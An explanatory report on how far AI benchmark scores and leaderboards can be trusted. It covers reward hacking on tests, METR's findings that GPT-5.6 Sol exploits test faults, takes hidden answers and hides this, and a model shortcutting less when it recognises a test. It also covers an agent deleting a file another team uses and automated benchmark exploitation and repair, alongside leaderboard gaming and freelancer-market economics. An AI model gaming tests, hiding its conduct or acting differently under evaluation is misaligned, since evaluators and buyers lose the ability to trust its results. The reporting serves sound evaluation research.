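Vendors don't always check for this kind of inflation. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the technical documents of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate hacking ability, but none of the four reports auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic removed cheated runs from the coding scores of Claude Opus 4.7 but did not apply the same check to its hacking scores.

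### A score that depended on how testers counted

METR found a more serious case in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited faults in METR's test setup, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done.

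The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with the cheated runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts them as failures. R&D World reports the results of all three options:

| How METR counted cheated runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |

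Excluding the cheated runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and METR had few of those to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's ability.

A buyer comparing Sol with a rival could have reached opposite conclusions from the same test. METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol was behind that model if cheated runs counted as failures and far ahead if they counted as successes.

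OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, which gave it a chance to soften the findings. The published findings are still unflattering, and METR praised the company for catching cheating through its own monitoring and sharing what it found. Most buyers will not have an evaluator like METR to tell them when a number means little.

### Why the rates differ so much

Published cheating rates run from less than 1% to more than a third. One earlier audit of Cybench, the benchmark in the Dreadnode study, found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR's 2025 work found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks.

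Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. Kouremetis and colleagues included failed attempts, and they counted a web search as cheating if its wording showed the model was looking for the solution. The earlier audit that found 3.4% looked only at successful runs. The denominators also differ, since 37.1% is a share of passes and AISI's figures are shares of all runs.

The testers' instructions to the models probably matter even more. In the Dreadnode study, 96.4% of the cheating without an instruction involved web search, which the researchers had provided and not restricted. Whether that is resourceful or dishonest makes little difference to a buyer, since a model that finds a published solution has not shown that it can break into a system nobody has written about.

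Once the models had an explicit rule against cheating, they attempted it on 18.6% of tasks with the short instruction and 8.5% with the stern one. AISI's tasks also came with rules, and its range of 7.8% to 14.1% is close to those rates. The models and tasks differed, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the two studies' findings differ less than their headline numbers do.

Gaming also depends partly on opportunity. When the stern instruction made web search riskier, seven models began probing the test environment, which they hadn't done before. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Datacurve that flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, for using the same version-history shortcut that inflated IQuest-Coder-V1's score.

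### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The reports were based on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 safety benchmarks that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a news report in Ukrainian, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

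Gray Swan's results compare vendors at one moment, so they can't show by themselves that cheating has fallen. They also include bad conduct that would not distort a leaderboard. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Some evidence suggests that newer models take shortcuts or circumvent controls less often. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as circumventing controls, though a vendor has an interest in saying so. An outside researcher, peralice (2026), tested two versions of an Anthropic model in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%.

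The same experiment is also the best reason for caution. When the researcher added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. So the newer model may behave better partly because it can tell when it is being tested. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task with known flaws, where nothing was planted to tempt it. The researcher calls these results very tentative because they took only a couple of days to produce.

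Even a recent model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on Gray Swan's test and in about 30% on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing.

If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its benchmark scores are less inflated, but it may still cheat when customers use it. Carmakers' emissions software similarly let cars pollute more on the road than in tests. After testing Sol, METR raised a related worry that a sudden drop in visible cheating could mean models had learned to avoid detection. METR found Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that METR would also notice more serious problems.

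For now, the variation in score inflation between vendors may matter more to buyers than the average, because uneven inflation is what makes scores less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model. If one vendor's model takes shortcuts in 1% of cases and another's in 60%, their raw scores are hard to compare on any test where shortcuts are available.

### Repairing a benchmark

AI can also repair benchmarks. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent the flaws that BenchJack had found and had it patch all ten benchmarks. In nearly every case the patch stopped the original exploit. The researchers then reran BenchJack on the patched benchmarks to see whether it could find other exploits.

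| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks gamed before repair | Tasks gamed after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
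| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long coding projects | 100% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks at the top of the table. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could game fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld.

These four had better designs from the start. The best predictor of whether a repair would hold was whether the grading program reads its results from somewhere the model can't write to, such as a separate computer. In most of the other six, the model and the grading program share an environment, and each patch only gives the model another file to work around. MLE-bench has a different weakness, which is that anyone can recover its hidden answers from data published elsewhere. Fixing such problems means rebuilding the benchmark, which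 is slower and more expensive than patching it.

It has become cheap to find flaws in a public benchmark and to fix the ones found. It is not yet cheap to beat a well-isolated test that has been through a few rounds of repair. Even when BenchJack scores zero on a test, flaws may remain that a stronger coding agent might find.

None of these studies tracks costs over time, so it is a matter of judgement whether attack or repair is getting cheaper faster. Better coding agents help both sides. Attackers have the advantage on badly designed benchmarks, because they need only one flaw that affects every task, while defenders have to close all such flaws. On well-designed benchmarks, three automated rounds put the defender ahead, and the repair protects every score earned on the new version. Attackers are probably ahead overall for now, because six of these ten benchmarks still need rebuilding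 and new benchmarks appear every month.

Checking individual scores is not getting easier as quickly. Kouremetis and colleagues used an AI judge to read their 1,518 runs, but it missed signs of cheating in long records. They added an automatic search for suspicious actions and a human reviewer for disputed cases. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes results and says the extra work slows it down.

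Isolation stops a model from tampering with the grading, but only a held-out test stops a vendor from training on questions it has already seen.

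## Do buyers still trust AI leaderboards and published scores?

People who choose AI products still look at published scores, but many don't think the scores are enough to decide on. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* summarises interviews that Hardy and colleagues published in 2025 with practitioners who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. Everyone used the scores to compare models. Academic researchers considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking progress, but people working on products or policy often judged them inadequate for a substantive decision, even when their own organisation had built the benchmark.

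The interviewees mainly complained that benchmarks had vague targets and didn't reflect real use, which would be a problem even if nobody gamed them. The interviews also took place before a dispute over the most popular AI leaderboard in April 2025 and OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to drop a leading coding benchmark, both of which gave buyers new reasons for doubt.

### Choosing the best of many tries

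Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and became the standard place to compare chatbots. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, on the same scale as chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that scores 17 points higher should win about 52%.

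Visitors make up the questions, so a developer can't simply memorise the answers, but it could choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and could withhold scores they didn't like. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

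Testing many versions raises the best score partly through luck. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model, and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Further votes on the winning copy would remove this advantage. The versions may also differ in how much voters like them. Picking the best version then gives a lasting advantage, but it helps a buyer only if the buyer wants what Arena's voters want.

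To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but the figures in the paper's text are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, although the gain should grow with the number of versions.

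Arena's operators disputed much of this in *Our response*. They pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. They also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that makes the same case, describes simulating identical submissions, and an estimate made that way covers only the gain from luck. Developers normally test different versions, and the operators accept that this can raise a score. They regard such testing as a benefit because it helps a developer find its best model.

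Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely voters' tastes match quality. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but barely improved results on other tasks. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Still, it suggests that a developer can greatly improve a model's performance on Arena-style questions with little improvement elsewhere.

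Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had received less than 30% between them. Frankel and Kartik's model suggests that this inequality may matter more to buyers than the average inflation in scores.

### The Llama 4 episode

A dispute about statistics became a scandal when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. One of the new models, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then had to correct himself because the model with the high score was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but Willison missed this even though he regularly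 writes about new models.

The operators released more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then tested the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

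Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to start a rival company when he gave the interview, but the admission also reflected badly on a company he had helped to lead.

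A buyer who chose Maverick for its ranking would have received a different model from the one voters had liked. The false impression lasted only days because the released model was free to download and users soon noticed the difference. It would probably have lasted longer if Meta had kept both versions on its own computers.

### What Arena changed

In their response, the operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they would label its model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from before release stays preliminary until the public version has received enough new votes, however many versions the developer tested. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model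 is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

These rules would have caught the Llama 4 substitution, but they still allow private testing. Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has clearly adopted only the last.

| Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers receive these scores privately and may withdraw a model |
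| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Multiple versions allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

New votes remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having tried 27 versions on Arena's voters and released their favorite. The rules don't require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tried.

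### Why OpenAI dropped its own benchmark

SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers check problems from the original SWE-bench and keep 500 that seemed fair. Its scores became standard in announcements of new models, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the automatic tests for grading fixes were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One accepted a fix only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", although a programmer could have solved the problem without it.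 Other tests checked for features that the problem hadn't asked for.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a problem's ID number.

The two faults made each other worse because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test. The remaining differences between top scores therefore increasingly reflected memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. On a 500-problem benchmark, those account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

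The flawed problems also roughly limit what a model can score without having memorized the answers. There are about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark, so such a model might score no higher than around 84%, however good it was. A vendor that had kept the benchmark out of its training data would have looked worse than its rivals for doing so.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, although BenchJack could game that benchmark too. OpenAI found some contamination in it, but this was rarer, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI also points to GDPval, where professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This makes it harder to game but much more expensive.

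Outsiders had reached a similar view of the old benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, marks it as "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Buyers lost one signal when OpenAI stopped reporting its score on the benchmark, though the company kept selling coding models.

### A different set of tests for every model

Even accurate scores are of limited use if each vendor reports results on different benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases and 231 benchmarks. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

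The most common benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and both include the tenth most common about 6% of the time.

The labels for a single benchmark also varied. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others described it as a test of reasoning or of a model's ability to act as an agent. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence".

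Criticism of a benchmark didn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the benchmark came out after that report.

Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Developers may choose different tests because they sell different products, and a mathematics score is irrelevant to a video model. The dataset also leaves out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release and may contain more results. It records only what developers published, so it can't show how many bad scores they withheld.

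A missing score tells buyers little, partly because there are 231 benchmarks to choose from. The developer may have scored poorly, never run the test, or considered it irrelevant. Buyers therefore can't assume the worst about every missing score, as they could about the unlabelled boxes in Grossman's example.

### Can rankings survive inflated scores?

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that these problems together make it very hard to tell real progress from exaggeration, which erodes public confidence. It compares AI benchmarks unfavourably with school and professional exams, which have supervisors, identity checks and new questions each time. AI developers can often train their models on the test questions, rerun the test as many times as they like and report the results they prefer.

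They also point out that a benchmark can favour one model without any cheating. Suppose two models each solve a different half of the problems of some type. If a test contains only problems that the first solves and the second fails, the first will score 100% and the second zero. They argue that Humanity's Last Exam similarly gave an advantage to any model outside a chosen five, because its creators kept only questions that those five had got wrong.

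Wohnig and colleagues make a strong case that scores are distorted, but they don't measure whether confidence in them has fallen. Some of the researchers also have a stake in PeerBench, the supervised testing platform they propose as an alternative.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt agrees that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but considers them fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He also thinks people can still learn more from flawed benchmarks than that diagnosis suggests. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised researchers to lock their test questions away, but researchers put them on the internet. Exact scores proved unreliable, but the order of the models usually held up when researchers tested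 them again on new data.

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition in the 2010s. In 2019, researchers built a new set of test photographs by following the original procedure. As Koyejo describes, existing models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Someone who had picked the top model from the old ranking would still have had one of the best.

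The ImageNet result is weaker support for today's rankings than it may seem. The researchers concluded that accuracy had dropped because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because years of competition had tuned the models to the old ones. The result therefore shows that rankings hold up on a harder test, but not that they hold up under gaming, since there seems to have been little of it.

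According to Hardt's own research, the main danger is that developers prepare for a test to different degrees. A model trained on many school mathematics problems will do well on a test of school mathematics. This isn't cheating, but it can put the model ahead of a more capable one that had no such training. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test, so that earlier preparation matters less.

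*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs only one example from the benchmark, after which the model trains on the other questions. Before this training, two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently. Afterwards, the rankings agreed much more closely. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from how the models had been prepared, and researchers could remove it. Most buyers can't, because retraining a model takes access and skills they don't have.

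For buyers, Hardt is probably right about large differences and Wohnig and colleagues about small ones. Preparation is unlikely to explain all of a 30-point lead. But the leading models are usually much closer than that, and Koyejo cites research that nearly half of widely used benchmarks no longer distinguish between them. Large customers are also likely to spend the most money when choosing between the top few products.

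Koyejo, who worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, thinks the two sides are talking about different uses of a score. A benchmark can help developers see whether they are moving in the right direction and still be poor evidence that a product is ready for use. In their announcements, vendors present scores suited to guiding development to people who need to know whether the product is ready.

### Looking for signs of collapse

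Strong AI developers are not leaving the market, as they would be if it were collapsing. The 11 developers in Benchmarking-Cultures-25 together released 139 models in 2025, or one every two to three days. Gray Swan's December 2026 comparison included recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheated least.

The number of releases is a crude measure, because a lemons market can still be full of products. Two-thirds of those 139 models were also open-weight, so their developers gave them away and must have hoped to earn money or influence in some other way. A low price for the model itself wouldn't drive these developers out, as it would the good sellers in the tool example.

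Developers also act as if scores matter. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, notes an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Spending that much suggests OpenAI expected the score to influence people, though they may have been investors or journalists more than customers.

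None of these studies measures prices or sales, which would be the most direct evidence. A shrinking price gap between strong and weak models would suggest a lemons market if customers' own trials still showed a large difference in quality. The price per word can mislead, because a weak model may need several attempts at a job that a strong one finishes in one.

Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, AI buyers can try a product first. Koyejo notes that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot, watch how the system performs and use it internally before committing. Published scores still save the team some work by narrowing a long list of products to two or three worth trying.

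Trials are easier for large buyers. To distinguish between an assistant that fixes 70% of its bugs and one that fixes 60%, a firm would need to try each of them on about 350 bugs, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm with 200 programmers could do that in a few weeks. A firm with five would need months, and by then both products might have changed. Small buyers therefore have more reason to rely on published scores, even though they are no better at judging which ones to believe.

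Regulators are in the hardest position. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* finds that governments increasingly use benchmarks to assess the possible harms of AI systems. Koyejo points out that a regulator can't easily try a system on the public and decide afterwards, and that companies will optimise for whatever test the regulator writes into a rule.

### One model name, many hosts

The closest match to Akerlof's used cars may be the market for hosting open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and sell access to it, so several companies may offer the same model under the same name. Customers can see each host's price and speed, but not how it runs the model.

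A host can cut its costs through quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits so they take up less memory. This often has little effect on the answers, but heavy quantization can make them worse. A host might also limit how much text the model can handle, or set it up incorrectly. The benchmark scores customers have seen usually come from the original model.

Suppose hosting the full model costs $1.00 for a certain amount of text and hosting a heavily compressed version costs $0.60. Customers would pay $1.30 for the full model and $0.80 for the compressed one if they could tell them apart. If they can't, and a share s of hosts compress the model, customers will pay 1.30 − 0.50s dollars. Once more than 60% of hosts compress it, the price drops below $1.00 and hosts that serve the full model lose money on every sale.

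This market lacks some protections that buyers have elsewhere. A careless host can benefit from a reputation that the model's developer earned, and a customer who gets poor answers may blame the model instead of the host. The host can also change its settings at any time, so buyers face moral hazard as well as hidden quality.

Small differences are hard to detect from a few answers, since a model's answers vary anyway. If the full model answers 70% of a customer's questions correctly and the compressed one 67%, the customer would need about 3,800 questions for each host to detect the difference reliably, by the same standard as in the trial of coding assistants. Most customers will never run a test that large, and it would cost much less per customer if one organisation ran it and published the results.

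Open weights make such a test possible because the tester can run the original model and compare its answers with each host's. Outsiders can't do that with a model that only its developer has. The developer of an open-weight model also has a reason to pay for the test, since bad hosts damage its reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a tool for checking whether other companies' versions behave like its own.

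## What do buyers do when a signal of quality stops being reliable?

On Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, AI made good application letters almost effortless to write in 2023. Employers began to give less weight to the letters and more to workers' past reviews, and they still filled about as many jobs at about the same pay. The site records applications, prices and hires, so it shows buyers' behaviour much more clearly than AI leaderboards do.

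An employer on the site posts a job, such as fixing a web page, and workers reply with a price and a short letter. The site ranks the replies mainly by a reputation score, which it calculates from each worker's history and reviews. The employer may message some applicants privately, which researchers call a callback, and then hires one of them or nobody.

Employers rarely know the applicants. More than 99.9% of the applications Galdin and Silbert studied came from workers who had never worked for that employer. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes. A letter that addressed the details of the job at least showed that the worker had read the post. This signal never took much time to send, since before ChatGPT workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading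 a post and replying to it.

### Employers discount the letters

In April 2023, the site launched a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Plans costing $8.95 a month or more included it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post. This measure ignores style, but before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another was 17% more likely to win the job.

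Cui and colleagues measured the tool's effect on the letters by comparing workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Access helped weaker writers most, so their letters became harder to tell from those of better writers. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button.

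Before the launch, roughly 7% of applications got a callback, and a letter one standard deviation more tailored had about a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of getting one. After the launch, that advantage fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have come from ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe, but the result fits the prediction that buyers who can't identify inflated claims will discount all of them.

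Employers reacted within a month. The link fell by 51% among those who had hired on the site before and by 28.5% among those who had not. Few employers hire there often enough to learn from a series of bad hires, so Cui and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones noticed how the applications had changed. Buyers of AI products may find such a change harder to notice. An employer who opens 50 polished letters can see that something is different, but a buyer who sees five high benchmark scores may conclude that the models have improved.

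As the letters lost influence, the weight of reputation scores in callbacks rose by 22%. Their weight in job offers didn't change significantly, so employers seem to have used reviews mainly to decide whom to talk to. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews.

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to a conversation, a hire or finished work. Average bids and average winning bids also stayed level.

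These market-wide results compare one period with another, with no unaffected market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the site introduced its tool, so the tool may not have caused all of the employers' response. That matters little here, because both made good letters easier to write.

### What a good letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert covered a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024, and a narrower set of jobs. Their data contain about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. They had a language model grade the letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker understood the goal of the task, and gave extra weight to signs that the letter was specific to the job.

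Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth $15. Employers still considered the letters but gave them much less weight.

Employers had good reason to discount the letters. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the time a worker spent still predicted a good rating, but the quality of the letter did not. Among letters from the site's tool, the higher-scoring ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time. Employers can't see how long an applicant took, so they had lost their only way to gauge it.

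### A simulated market without letters

These comparisons can't show how good the hired workers were, or separate the loss of the signal from everything else AI changed. So Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a letter, as in Spence's theory of signalling. They estimated that employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. They then removed the letters from the model, so employers could choose only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

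| Outcome in the simulation | Change when letters disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | 19% lower |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% higher |
| Share of jobs filled | From 40.86% to 40.23% |
| Average winning bid | From $108.02 to $102.68 |
| Workers' total gain | 4% lower |
| Employers' total gain | Less than 1% higher |
| Total gain for both | 1% lower |

Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Workers earn less, but they no longer spend time writing letters, and the less able workers who get more of the jobs tend to have lower costs.

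In this simulation, workers who are both able and expensive lose the most. Employers hire workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost 24% less often than before. Good sellers with high costs are also the first to suffer in a lemons market. The simulated workers lose jobs to weaker competitors, but the total number of jobs that go ahead falls only slightly.

### Different workers, similar totals

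The simulation and the observed totals are compatible because an employer who hires a weaker worker still fills the job. Jobs in Cui and colleagues' data attracted 51 applications on average, so an employer who overlooked the best applicant had many others to choose from.

Some of the simulated changes are too small to show clearly in the real data. The simulated share of jobs filled drops by about 0.6 percentage points. If employers filled around 40% of the jobs in the real data, chance alone could produce a difference of that size between the months before and after the launch. The simulated 5% fall in pay should be easier to detect, but the real fall may be smaller because employers still gave the letters some weight, while the simulation removes the signal completely.

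The raw figures in Galdin and Silbert's longer dataset show small declines. After ChatGPT's release, the share of jobs filled was 3% lower, and the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108. Both changes match the direction of the simulated ones, but AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how quickly workers could do them. Applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, which could have lowered prices through competition alone. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in applications right after the tool's launch, perhaps because the site limits how many each worker can send.

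The two studies seem to differ on how well reputation can replace the letters. Cui and colleagues think it partly made up for them. In Galdin and Silbert's model, visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are a poor substitute. But "ability" in the model means only the kind that a letter can reveal. Employers in the model would also pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for one who has never had a job on the site, possibly because reputation reveals other kinds of ability, though the model can't be used to check this. Reviews may therefore be more useful than the 3% suggests.

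Neither study observed ability directly. Galdin and Silbert infer it from the effort workers put into applications and the prices they ask, so an excellent programmer who doesn't bother with cover letters would look less able than they are. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) measured how accurately people judged job applicants and start-up founders in experiments on hiring and investing. When the applicants and founders had access to ChatGPT, accuracy fell by 4% to 9%, but it rose for those from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because weak English had been hiding their ability.

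AI doesn't always give applicants an advantage either. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

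The largest gap in the Freelancer evidence concerns workers who leave. Galdin and Silbert's simulation keeps the same workers applying for the same jobs, however badly they do, and Cui and colleagues could follow the market for only five months after the launch. If able workers win 19% fewer jobs, some may eventually look for work elsewhere, and the total loss could then exceed 1%. A market collapse depends on able workers leaving, so the results can't rule one out in the long run. They do show that a signal can lose half its influence without the market collapsing within a few months.

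### A label that is sometimes wrong

Employers on Freelancer could still use reviews, but other buyers may have only a partly reliable score. Some groups in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues were in this position. Participants could hand decisions to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. A correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time, earning an average of 27 coins per decision, and lemons were right 15% of the time, earning 4.5. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, earning an average of 16.5 coins.

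Some groups saw a label showing each system's test accuracy. The label was about 90% for all good systems and a third of the lemons, and about 65% for the other lemons. A system's quality was therefore certain only when its label was low.

How far to trust a high label depends on how common lemons are. If 60% of the ten systems are lemons, there are four good systems and six lemons, and two of the lemons have the high label. Four of the six systems with that label are good, so the chance of getting a good one is 2/3. With 90% lemons, one good system shares the label with three lemons, and the chance is 1/4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answers for any share of lemons, s:

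P(good | high label) = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + s/3)

| Share of lemons | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Expected coins, random system | Expected coins, high label | Measured gain from labels per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 20.3 | 24.2 | 36.4 coins |
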